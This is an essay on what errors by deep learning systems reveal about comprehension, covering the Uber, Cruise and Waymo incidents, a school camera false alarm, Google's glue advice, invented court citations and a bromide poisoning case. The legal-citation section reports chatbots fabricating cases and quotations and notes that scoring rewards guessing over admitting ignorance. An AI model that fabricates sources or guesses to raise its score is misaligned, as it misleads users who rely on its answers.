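# Silly and dangerous errors of deep learning systems, and what they show about comprehension

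## What counts as an error, and what understanding could mean

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence behind today's chatbots, image recognition and driverless cars. Its programs are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights until the program makes few errors on a stock of examples. Some of these networks now solve research problems in mathematics, but they also get simple things wrong. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 53 language models, which are networks that predict text and, after further training, answer questions. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, only five reliably answered "drive". In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software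 had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

Mistakes like these lead people to doubt that the systems understand anything at all, in the sense of grasping what a question or a picture means. Researchers have not settled the matter, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the field "remains deeply divided" on language models. Researchers disagree partly about what the networks do and partly about what "understand" should mean.

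### How training works

An image classifier assigns a label to a photograph. The photograph is represented as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for the strength of red, green and blue. The label is also a number. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses 1 for cat, 2 for chicken and 3 for dog. For each photograph, the network computes one score per label. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to one.

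Training needs a measure of how wrong those probabilities are. The usual measure, cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. *Introduction to Learning*, a chapter of an MIT textbook, gives the example of a photograph of a guitarfish, a kind of ray, for which the network gives the correct label a probability of about 40 per cent. The loss is −log 0.4, or about 0.92. At 90 per cent it would be about 0.11, and at 1 per cent about 4.6. An optimisation procedure changes the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the average loss over the training pictures, and repeats this many times.

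Nothing in the training procedure refers to fish. If someone swapped the label numbers for cats and dogs throughout the data, training would run as before and produce an equally good classifier. The goal is a low average loss on the examples, and any rule that achieves it will do. A puzzle in the MIT chapter shows that very different rules can fit the same examples. An old mathematics book uses an unknown symbol ⋆, with 2 ⋆ 3 = 36, 7 ⋆ 1 = 49, 5 ⋆ 2 = 100 and 2 ⋆ 2 = 16. The natural guess is "multiply, then square", which makes 3 ⋆ 5 equal to 225. But a rule that lists those four answers and gives zero for everything else also fits the examples perfectly. Developers guard against such rules by testing on cases they kept out of training. This exposes the list, but not a rule that fails only on cases unlike any in the collection.

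A language model trains in much the same way on text. Its labels are the tokens (words and pieces of words) in its vocabulary, and its task at each point is to predict the next one. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) describes how the developer first trains a network to predict a very large body of text, then draws out its abilities with prompting, finetuning and reinforcement learning. Finetuning is more training on selected examples. Reinforcement learning scores each output and changes the weights to raise the score. The people who write the examples or grade the answers read for meaning, but the network receives only more text and a number. OpenAI tracks its progress by how well its models predict text they have not seen. It concedes that this "does not directly correspond to a task we care about", but still uses the measure because better prediction has brought new abilities.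 As the loss on OpenAI's own test data fell from about 0.99 to about 0.76, its models went from fluent conversation to groundbreaking results in mathematics.

So meaning appears in neither training goal. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Bender and Koller treat this as decisive for language models. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent behind it, and argue that a system with access only to expressions cannot learn that relation. Their argument covers systems trained only to predict text, and many current models get other training too. A training goal can also leave out something that is useful for reaching it, so a system might learn that thing anyway. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that stop relying on memorised facts and develop a compact "circuit", an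 internal mechanism that connects the facts. In the ⋆ puzzle, that would be the move from the list to the rule. To find out whether a given network has made such a move, we have to examine it, and its errors are one place to look.

### Silly errors and dangerous ones

People don't use the training loss to decide what counts as an error. If a classifier shown a guitarfish gives that label 40 per cent and every other label less, its answer is right even though its loss is sizeable. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) quotes a chatbot that answered the car wash question by saying that walking was "definitely faster and more convenient". That may be quite a likely continuation of a question about a 50-metre trip, but it is an error because it is no use to someone with a dirty car.

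A silly error is one that almost anyone would notice, with no special knowledge. Researchers can measure this. Li and colleagues gave human raters 100 everyday dilemmas of the car wash type, and the raters chose the sensible action in 96.5 per cent of their ratings. That figure slightly overstates how well people do, because the raters' agreement also decided which dilemmas stayed in the test. A dangerous error is one that seriously harms somebody, whether or not anyone could have noticed it.

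Some errors are both silly and deadly, such as failing to recognise a woman with a bicycle on a lit road. Advising someone to walk to the car wash is silly but harmless. But the same slip could send a patient to the nearest pharmacy when that pharmacy cannot fill the prescription, so the harm a silly error does may depend on little more than the topic. Other errors are harmful without being silly. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) observe that the limits of AI systems often come to light only after serious failures in fields such as healthcare and law. They cite the New York lawyers sanctioned in 2023 for a brief that relied on fake cases from ChatGPT. An invented case looks much like a real one until somebody searches for it. Still other errors are neither silly nor dangerous. Few people would notice, or be harmed, if a classifier mixed up two species of ray.

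The harm an error causes is a poor guide to comprehension, because it depends on where people install a system and what safeguards they put around it. The Tempe car's design left emergency braking to a human operator, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash. The silliness of an error seems to be a better guide, because if a person made the same mistake, an onlooker would wonder whether that person had understood the question.

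### Two programs and a falling object

Chen and colleagues, a team from psychology, philosophy and computer science, set out the options for what machine understanding could be, without defending a theory of their own. They start by replacing "Does AI understand?" with "Does system S understand target T?" Both S and T must be specified. S might be language models in general, one trained model, that model with web search, or the model together with the person who prompts it. T might be English grammar, or a patient. A mistake by one model without tools is therefore, at most, evidence that this model, without tools, doesn't understand the subject of the question.

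Their main example compares two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP contains a table of observed times and distances. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared, so it gives 4.9 metres after one second and 19.6 metres after two. The observations reflect air resistance, which the formula ignores. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76 per cent.

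Two imaginary scientists consider the result. Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply because it scores higher. Dr Decode prefers EQUATION because its internal workings capture something about how distance depends on time, whereas LOOK-UP has only a list. Neither disputes the numbers, so running the same test again would not settle their disagreement. Dr Benchmark takes the score to be at least part of what understanding is, while Dr Decode takes it only as evidence of understanding, and thinks it is misleading in this case.

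### Four things that understanding might require

Dr Decode holds a model-based account, which says that understanding depends on what a system has inside it. People who use this account often look for a world model, an internal representation whose structure matches that of the thing represented. EQUATION has one, on a very small scale. *Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes two computer scientists on whether current systems have world models. Yann LeCun wrote in 2022 that machine learning was still far from human reliability and that the ability to learn world models might be what it lacked. Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that language models already build world models good enough to count as some understanding of the world. LeCun and Ng agree on what understanding requires but differ over whether the machines have it, which is the reverse of the two doctors' disagreement.

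Nobody has settled which internal properties the account should require, and a system might have the right ones without using them. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it; few would say that this person understands the law. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) rejects the approach outright, arguing that a representation has meaning only through the people who interpret and use it, so a richer one brings a machine no closer to meaning.

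On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do. This view descends partly from Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use, and from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. Dr Benchmark holds a crude version, which judges understanding by the score on one test. Judging it by performance on new cases reverses the verdict. When asked for the distance after 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has no entry to return. It is hard, though, to decide how much ability to infer from a finite set of answers. If EQUATION does well for objects in a vacuum, it may be too generous to say that it understands falling objects in general, and one way to decide is to look inside it after all.

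According to the philosopher David Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), understanding requires both an adequate internal model, with stable links to what it represents, and reliable predictions based on that model. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet this standard already but fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding, partly because what they learn does little to unify different phenomena.

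One can add a requirement about causal history to either account. Suppose a network labels a photograph "class 949". That number is tied to strawberries because the training pictures for class 949 showed strawberries and the people who labelled them had strawberries in mind. Some philosophers say that language models inherit a suitable history from the people who wrote their training text, who had dealings with actual strawberries. Others insist on bodily contact with the world, or on an intention to communicate. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the Harvard philosopher Cheryl Chen says that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. By this standard LOOK-UP does rather well, if its entries come from real measurements, although it is connected only to particular falls on Earth and not to anything as general as gravity.

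The other possible addition is subjective experience. The philosopher Stephen Turner, whom Chen and colleagues quote, gives the example of a mother who thinks her teenage daughter has yet to learn what love means. The girl can use the word correctly but lacks the experience. Requiring experience is most plausible for understanding other people, such as someone who is grieving. The requirement does not distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION, but it may explain some of the appeal of John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook and understands none of them.

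### What an error could count against

Errors count most directly against understanding on an ability-based account, because failing to do something is itself a partial lack of understanding. How much understanding is missing is an open question. EQUATION errs more often than LOOK-UP on the test, 24 per cent of the time against 17, but its errors all come from neglecting air resistance. LOOK-UP's failure at 2.5 seconds means it also fails at every other time missing from its table. Finding out which other cases go wrong along with an error is therefore more informative than counting errors.

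On a model-based account of understanding, a system may make an error because it lacks an internal model, has a faulty one, or has a sound one and fails to apply it, like the person with Newton's law in the brain. The wrong answer looks the same in each case, so telling them apart requires evidence about the inside of the network.

Errors give little evidence about whether a system meets the requirement of causal history. A system can make many mistakes despite having the right history, and without that history it would lack understanding even if it made none. One exception is "model collapse", in which repeated training on machine-made data ruins a network's performance because the data have lost their connection to the original source. In that case, the errors are a sign of damaged history. As for subjective experience, there is no accepted way to measure it, and since a right answer could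 not show that it was present, it is hard to see how a wrong answer could show that it was absent.

Understanding also comes in degrees, so an error may show that a system's understanding is shallow without showing that it has none. Newton's laws of motion are deeper than Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which follow from them. Someone who knew only Kepler's laws couldn't explain why an apple falls but would still understand something about planets.

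Silly errors in particular need careful interpretation for another reason. Chen and colleagues point out that a high score on the bar exam is good evidence of legal understanding in a law student because people who score well usually have certain other knowledge and abilities. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth with no legal experience and perhaps without the general ability that the exam measures in humans. Failures need the same caution, since a person who sincerely proposed walking to the car wash would probably be confused about much else, but we would need separate evidence to conclude that a language model is.

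That evidence includes incident reports, which record what went wrong in use, and controlled experiments, which change one detail of a picture or question at a time to find out why. Studies of network internals, comparisons with people and repeated tests on newer models can help show whether an error comes from a lack of comprehension or from something narrower. Philosophers dispute how much any of this evidence could prove.

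## Accidents and false alarms from driverless cars and cameras

Many times a second, the software of a driverless car detects objects with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), assigns each object to a category such as vehicle or pedestrian, predicts where it will go, and plans a path that avoids it. A crash can start with an error in any of these steps, and during testing a person behind the wheel is there to catch such errors. Engineers also write some of the software by hand instead of training a network to do the job. We therefore need to know which part failed before treating a crash as evidence about what a neural network comprehends.

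### Tempe, March 2018

In the Uber crash, the car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 45 miles an hour (20 metres per second) on a dry road. The woman with the bicycle was crossing from the car's left, at a place with no crosswalk. Uber gave the NTSB's investigators the car's data, and their report shows in unusual detail how the software labelled her at each moment and where it predicted she would go.

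| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
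| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its tracking history, the list of places where the sensors had already detected it. The label usually came with a goal. For example, the software expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its tracking history.

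Two positions a second apart would have shown that the woman was moving sideways towards the car's lane, but the software lost her earlier positions whenever it changed her label. Even when a label lasted for a moment, the software used the goal attached to that label and wrongly predicted that she would travel along the road, like a car or a cyclist. A steady "pedestrian" label might have helped, because the software could then have predicted a crossing from her observed speed, even though it had no built-in goal of crossing the road for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. But it never labelled her a pedestrian, and the NTSB is not quite consistent about why. In one place it blames the missing crosswalk, and in another it says only that identifying objects is hard for any such system.

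The lost time mattered because of the car's stopping distance. A car moving at speed *v* and braking at a steady rate *a* travels *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, so from 20 metres per second the car needed about 29 metres. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, which raises the stopping distance to about 42 metres. The car was about 50 metres from the point of impact when the software first labelled the woman a bicycle, and about 22 metres away when the software first predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact.

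By then the car could not stop within Uber's limits. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for such emergencies, called "action suppression", because it worried about violent braking for hazards that did not exist. During the delay, the software held off braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second the car still could not stop in time, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car sounded an alert, began to slow gradually, and hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

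The human supervision failed too. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to react. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

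On the model-based account of understanding, the system arguably did not understand the scene. A driver who can't tell whether a dim shape is a car or a bicycle can still see it moving into the road, and doesn't think a new object has appeared each time the guess changes. Uber's software didn't treat an object as the same one when its label changed, and it didn't account for people crossing away from crosswalks. But both gaps appear to come from rules that Uber's engineers chose, so they tell us little about what a neural network can learn. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. The unstable labels are the most likely sign of a weakness in what the system had learned.

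Saying that the software "did not understand" also explains less than the engineering finding does. From the finding, we can predict which other cases would go wrong, such as any object that moves across a lane while its label keeps changing. Uber could also work out from it what to repair. The company made the software keep an object's history when its label changed, added crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians anywhere, and dropped action suppression. It then simulated the crash with a later version of the software, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Recognition had also improved by then, so the simulation doesn't show how much each change contributed.

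### San Francisco, October 2023

In San Francisco, a driverless taxi hit a woman after a human-driven car, one car length ahead in the next lane, struck her and threw her into the taxi's path. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that owned the taxi, hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent concluded that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car, but could not have predicted the accident.

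The worst errors came after the impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three from Exponent's report: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. As a result, the taxi drove on when it should have made an emergency stop, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

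California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. By Cruise's own account, one reason was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Koopman (2024), a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the events from Exponent's technical analysis and a companion report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise commissioned both reports, and the public version of Exponent's is redacted in places. The evidence is therefore less independent than that from the Tempe investigation, although that investigation also relied on data from the company involved.

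The three errors that Exponent identified explain why the taxi kept going. A lack of understanding is a more tempting explanation here because a driver who had just hit someone and could no longer see her would guess, without measuring anything, that she might be under the car. That explanation also suggests a rule, which is to stop whenever a person disappears close to the car, even if every other reading indicates that it is safe to drive. But an engineer could write that rule into the software in an afternoon, and it would be odd to say that the car then understood accidents.

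### A bag of crisps and a bald head

Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, uses Omnilert, a system that searches security camera video for weapons. On the evening of 20 October 2025 it flagged a 16-year-old student holding a crumpled bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. The system sent an alert for human review at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 three safety officials had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

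Police handcuffed the student at gunpoint, Andrea Stevens reported in the AFRO newspaper. He recalled "like eight cop cars" in an interview for WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. Both outlets reported that the software mistook the bag for a gun. But according to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education found that the student's hand movement had set off the alert, not the bag.

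That finding changes what the error suggests about comprehension. Software that mistakes a bag of crisps for a gun seems to lack any concept of a gun, but if it reacts to the way someone moves a hand, it may be picking up something that would make a human guard look twice. In either case, the alert was sent for people to check, and those who checked it got it right. The armed response happened because the principal reported an alert that others had already cancelled. The inspector general called for more staff training.

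An automatic camera made a harmless mistake in 2020 while streaming a match for the Scottish football club Inverness Caledonian Thistle. It was meant to follow the ball but repeatedly followed a linesman's bald head, so viewers at home missed parts of the game. The camera's perception failed even though nobody had altered the scene to cause the error, as researchers do in experiments with deliberately altered images. The software may have been relying on a shortcut, since a pale, round, moving patch in a football match is usually the ball.

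The camera did not understand football. Anyone who did would know that the ball does not stay on top of a man running along the touchline. But this lack of understanding was also there before the match and while the camera was following the ball correctly. Its task only required it to find the ball, and a better detector, or a rule to ignore anything outside the pitch, could have solved the problem without making it understand the game.

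### Closed lanes in Arizona and California

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had repeated trouble with closed roads in 2026. It described the early cases in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In April, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, a passenger whose Waymo drove through a construction zone that month says there were signs, lights and police in the distance "and it sped up."

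Waymo told the regulator that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The first is a failure of perception, while in the second the software may recognise the closure correctly but the planner drives into it to avoid another hazard. Waymo left the form's space for describing the cause blank. All its driverless cars had received new software by 29 June. According to NHTSA's record, the update improved recognition, changed the priorities, and slowed a car down if it detected that it might be in a construction zone.

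The errors happened again in the autumn. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that on 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the construction zones, and also suspended its freeway service in other states.

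Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One was for closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other was for intersections where people direct traffic, and it followed a collision. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, officers signalled to a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly hid an officer from view, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. As in Tempe, the software appears to have lost information it had already registered.

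Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because some had passed school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms extended. Regulators are investigating whether the fix worked, since most of the violations happened after Waymo said it was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

A lack of understanding may explain why driverless cars have trouble with cones, patrol cars, officers' hand signals and school buses alike. The engineering findings don't explain this pattern, because each recall describes only one defect. In all these situations, a person or a temporary sign has suspended the ordinary rules of the road. A driver who knows why the cones are there can cope with an arrangement they have never seen before, but a system that has only learned to recognise certain arrangements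 would keep failing on new ones, even after repairs.

The evidence for this is weak, though. The list includes only failures, and we can't tell from the recalls how many closed lanes and stopped buses Waymo's cars handled correctly. The June update may have prevented most errors of this kind, and the November closures may have involved a new defect that better engineering could remove.

### How often driverless cars crash

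Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company calculates that they were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, an article on the Czech motoring site Auto.cz, gives the rates as about 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres for Waymo and 2.34 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, that is about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,025 expected for human drivers. Waymo's cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, about three compared with an expected 58.

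Waymo worked out the human rate from police records in the five areas where it collected the data: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It adjusted this rate for location and road type, and counted its own crashes no matter who was at fault. Waymo has to report every crash to the federal government, while human drivers often don't tell the police about minor ones, so it applied a 32 per cent correction to the human injury crashes, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Waymo publishes its data, but it did the calculation itself.

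The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, independently studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. In Austin, however, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. The study covers less than a fifth of the miles in Waymo's comparison, and none of the recent ones, but its results make the company's figures hard to dismiss as publicity.

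The meaning of the figures is more debatable. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that critics object to Waymo comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with an average human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the difference mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Koopman argues in the same article that summary figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases. The IIHS's president, David Harkey, accepts that the cars are safer on a limited scale, but thinks the current data collection system is too poor to monitor a large expansion. Waymo concedes that the areas it studied get hardly any snow, and that it cannot adjust for every difference, such as the time of day.

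The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into construction zones. Even if it included freeways, those errors might not show up. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an article on the news site Tucson.com, reports that the federal data contain no Waymo incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction. Yet six Waymo cars had driven into construction zones there in April. The federal order that governs this reporting defines a crash as physical contact, and those cars seem to have touched nothing.

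Driverless cars can therefore have a low crash rate and still have a poor grasp of certain situations. Waymo's software never drinks, dozes off or looks at a phone, and these advantages could outweigh frequent confusion over cones. The average crash rate matters most to someone deciding whether to allow the cars on city streets. It is weaker evidence about comprehension, for the same reason that LOOK-UP's higher score did not settle whether it understood falling objects.

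### What case reports leave out

We cannot calculate an error rate from a case report, because it doesn't include the number of times the error could have happened. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), but Waymo had put more cars on the road, and the newspaper found that the crash rate per million miles was falling. There is no comparable figure for the cameras. Without knowing how many hours of video Omnilert scans, how many false alerts it sends and how many guns it misses, we cannot tell whether the false alarm at Kenwood was rare or routine.

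The cases that become well known are not typical either. According to Infobae, Waymo reported 797 crashes to the federal government over six months, and few of them could have made the news. Many are slight. In Phoenix, 40 per cent of collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Reporters choose cases in which somebody suffered or the machine looked foolish, and investigators choose the serious ones. This is a particular problem for judging comprehension, because people retell the errors that no person would have made. A collection of such stories would make any system seem to lack comprehension, however rarely it went wrong, because it would leave out the system's more humanlike mistakes.

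Case reports also lack a control, a second run of the same events with one thing changed. The simulations of the Tempe crash come closest, and they were possible only because the car had recorded so much data. Most incidents have only a plausible explanation, which may be wrong, as the one about the crisps seems to have been. Someone would have to film the same hand movement with an empty hand to find out whether the bag played any part in that alert.

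## Harmful and absurd answers from chatbots and agents

Chatbot mistakes can be hard to investigate, although they should be easier than car crashes because the question and answer are text that the user can save and anyone can try again. Many users don't keep the conversation, and a second attempt may give a different answer because chatbots pick their words partly at random and their makers keep replacing the underlying models. What we can learn from a case therefore depends on the evidence of what the chatbot wrote.

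### Jokes taken as advice

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, short answers written by a language model, above the search results of users across the United States. One of them advised people whose cheese slid off their pizza to mix "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" into the sauce. The advice seems to come from a joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier (Fortune, 2024). In *AI Overviews*, a blog post about that week's errors, Google acknowledged the glue advice but said that many other screenshots in circulation were fake.

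To produce an AI Overview, Google's search system finds web pages that match the question, and a language model then writes an answer based on them. According to Google, this makes outright invention rare, and errors usually come from a misread question, misread language on a page, or a shortage of good pages. With the pizza, the search found a page on the right subject, but the system treated a joke as sincere advice. A shortage of good pages helps explain the Overview's answer to "How many rocks should I eat?" Hardly anyone had asked Google that before or written about it seriously, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article on the subject, and the Overview relied on it.

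Google responded with more than a dozen changes. It limited the use of satire, and of forum posts in answers where they could mislead people, and it tried to stop Overviews from appearing for nonsensical questions. These changes keep certain pages and questions away from the model, so they don't require it to recognize jokes. 9to5Google later found Overviews recommending glue again, this time based on news articles about the original mistake. The new limits may have failed to stop this because news articles are neither satire nor forum posts.

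The second glue answer is more worrying. People miss jokes too, especially from strangers online, but hardly anyone could read an article that ridicules a piece of advice and take it as a recommendation. However, the model may have received only an extract that included the recipe but not the ridicule.

Google's chatbot Gemini made a similar mistake in June 2025, when the broadcaster Radio France asked it whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute and told it to use Radio France sources. Gemini followed the instruction, but it quoted a satirical radio segment as fact, including a lewd joke about Musk's arm. The answer appears in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC.

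A model that misses a joke fails to grasp meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, since the person who posted the recipe did not intend anyone to eat glue. But a few missed jokes can't show that a model never recognises a writer's intent, since nobody counted the jokes that these systems correctly ignored.

### Invented court cases

The New York brief of 2023 cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned them, the lawyers stood by the decisions and submitted apparent copies, which ChatGPT had also written. These details come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about such material. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his statement that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". The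 chatbot's role is better established here than in most incidents, because a judge examined the evidence and the false cases are in the court file.

A more recent case shows that a warning may do little to help. In May 2026, a federal judge in Louisiana found seven quotations in a brief that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk had already caught invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer then asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to correct them and filed the result without reading it through.

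Charlotin's explanation is that legal citations always have the same format, which a model can easily follow. A network trained to predict text can learn that a citation consists of two names, a volume, a page and a year, but a false citation has all of those too. Researchers at OpenAI, quoted by the EBU and BBC, say that training and testing reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8 points, and a blank would score better.

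Fabrication looks more like a failure of truthfulness than of comprehension, because the inventions tend to fit the subject well. A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University searched biomedical papers for references to works that do not exist. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references they checked were fabricated, yet all of them closely matched its narrow surgical topic, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

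An invented citation doesn't prove that a system fails to understand what citations are for. People who forge references know that a citation is supposed to direct the reader to a document. A system that invents one may not know this, or it may have learned to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

Errors about real cases might reveal more about comprehension. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports how the legal services company LawDistrict sorted 3,609 errors in court filings. Cases that did not exist made up 53 per cent and false quotations 20 per cent. In another 26 per cent, the filing wrongly described a real case. If the model had been given the text of the decision, that would be a misreading. If it was relying on what it had retained from training, it may have been guessing again, and the count doesn't separate the two.

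Specialised legal research tools look up real documents before they answer, but they still hallucinate at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, according to a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Some of those errors probably occur because the system fails to understand a text it has retrieved.

### A poisoned patient and three lost hikers

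After consulting ChatGPT, a 60-year-old man replaced the table salt (sodium chloride) in his diet with sodium bromide he bought online. He did this for three months, then went to hospital because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. Over the next day he became more paranoid, hallucinated and tried to escape, so the doctors held him involuntarily. He had bromide poisoning, and his blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He recovered during three weeks in hospital. His doctors described the case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*.

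The doctors never saw the conversation, so it is uncertain what ChatGPT told him. They worked out from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its answer included bromide and noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. When Live Science asked OpenAI for a response for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, the company pointed to its terms of service, which rule out using ChatGPT to diagnose or treat illness.

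The doctors thought it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have suggested bromide to a patient looking for a salt substitute. But an expert would know that the patient was asking about food, and the question the doctors describe putting to ChatGPT doesn't mention food. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning. If the man asked the same thing, the chatbot gave a chemically correct answer to an ambiguous question, and its fault was a lack of caution. If he told it about his diet, it failed to identify which facts mattered and so didn't understand the question.

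The evidence about the hikers is even thinner. At the end of August 2026, three novices left their base camp on Mount Shasta, in California, at 3 a.m., planning an eight-hour climb. They reached the top at 7 p.m., seven hours past the turnaround time rangers recommend. Descending in the dark, they strayed into a canyon, where one fell and injured his knee. Rescuers found them the next morning. The men told a sheriff's deputy that they had relied heavily on Gemini for their route and packing. The sheriff's office called this a "critical misstep" because Gemini had advised far too little food and water, according to CBS News' *Hikers rescued from California's Mount Shasta*.

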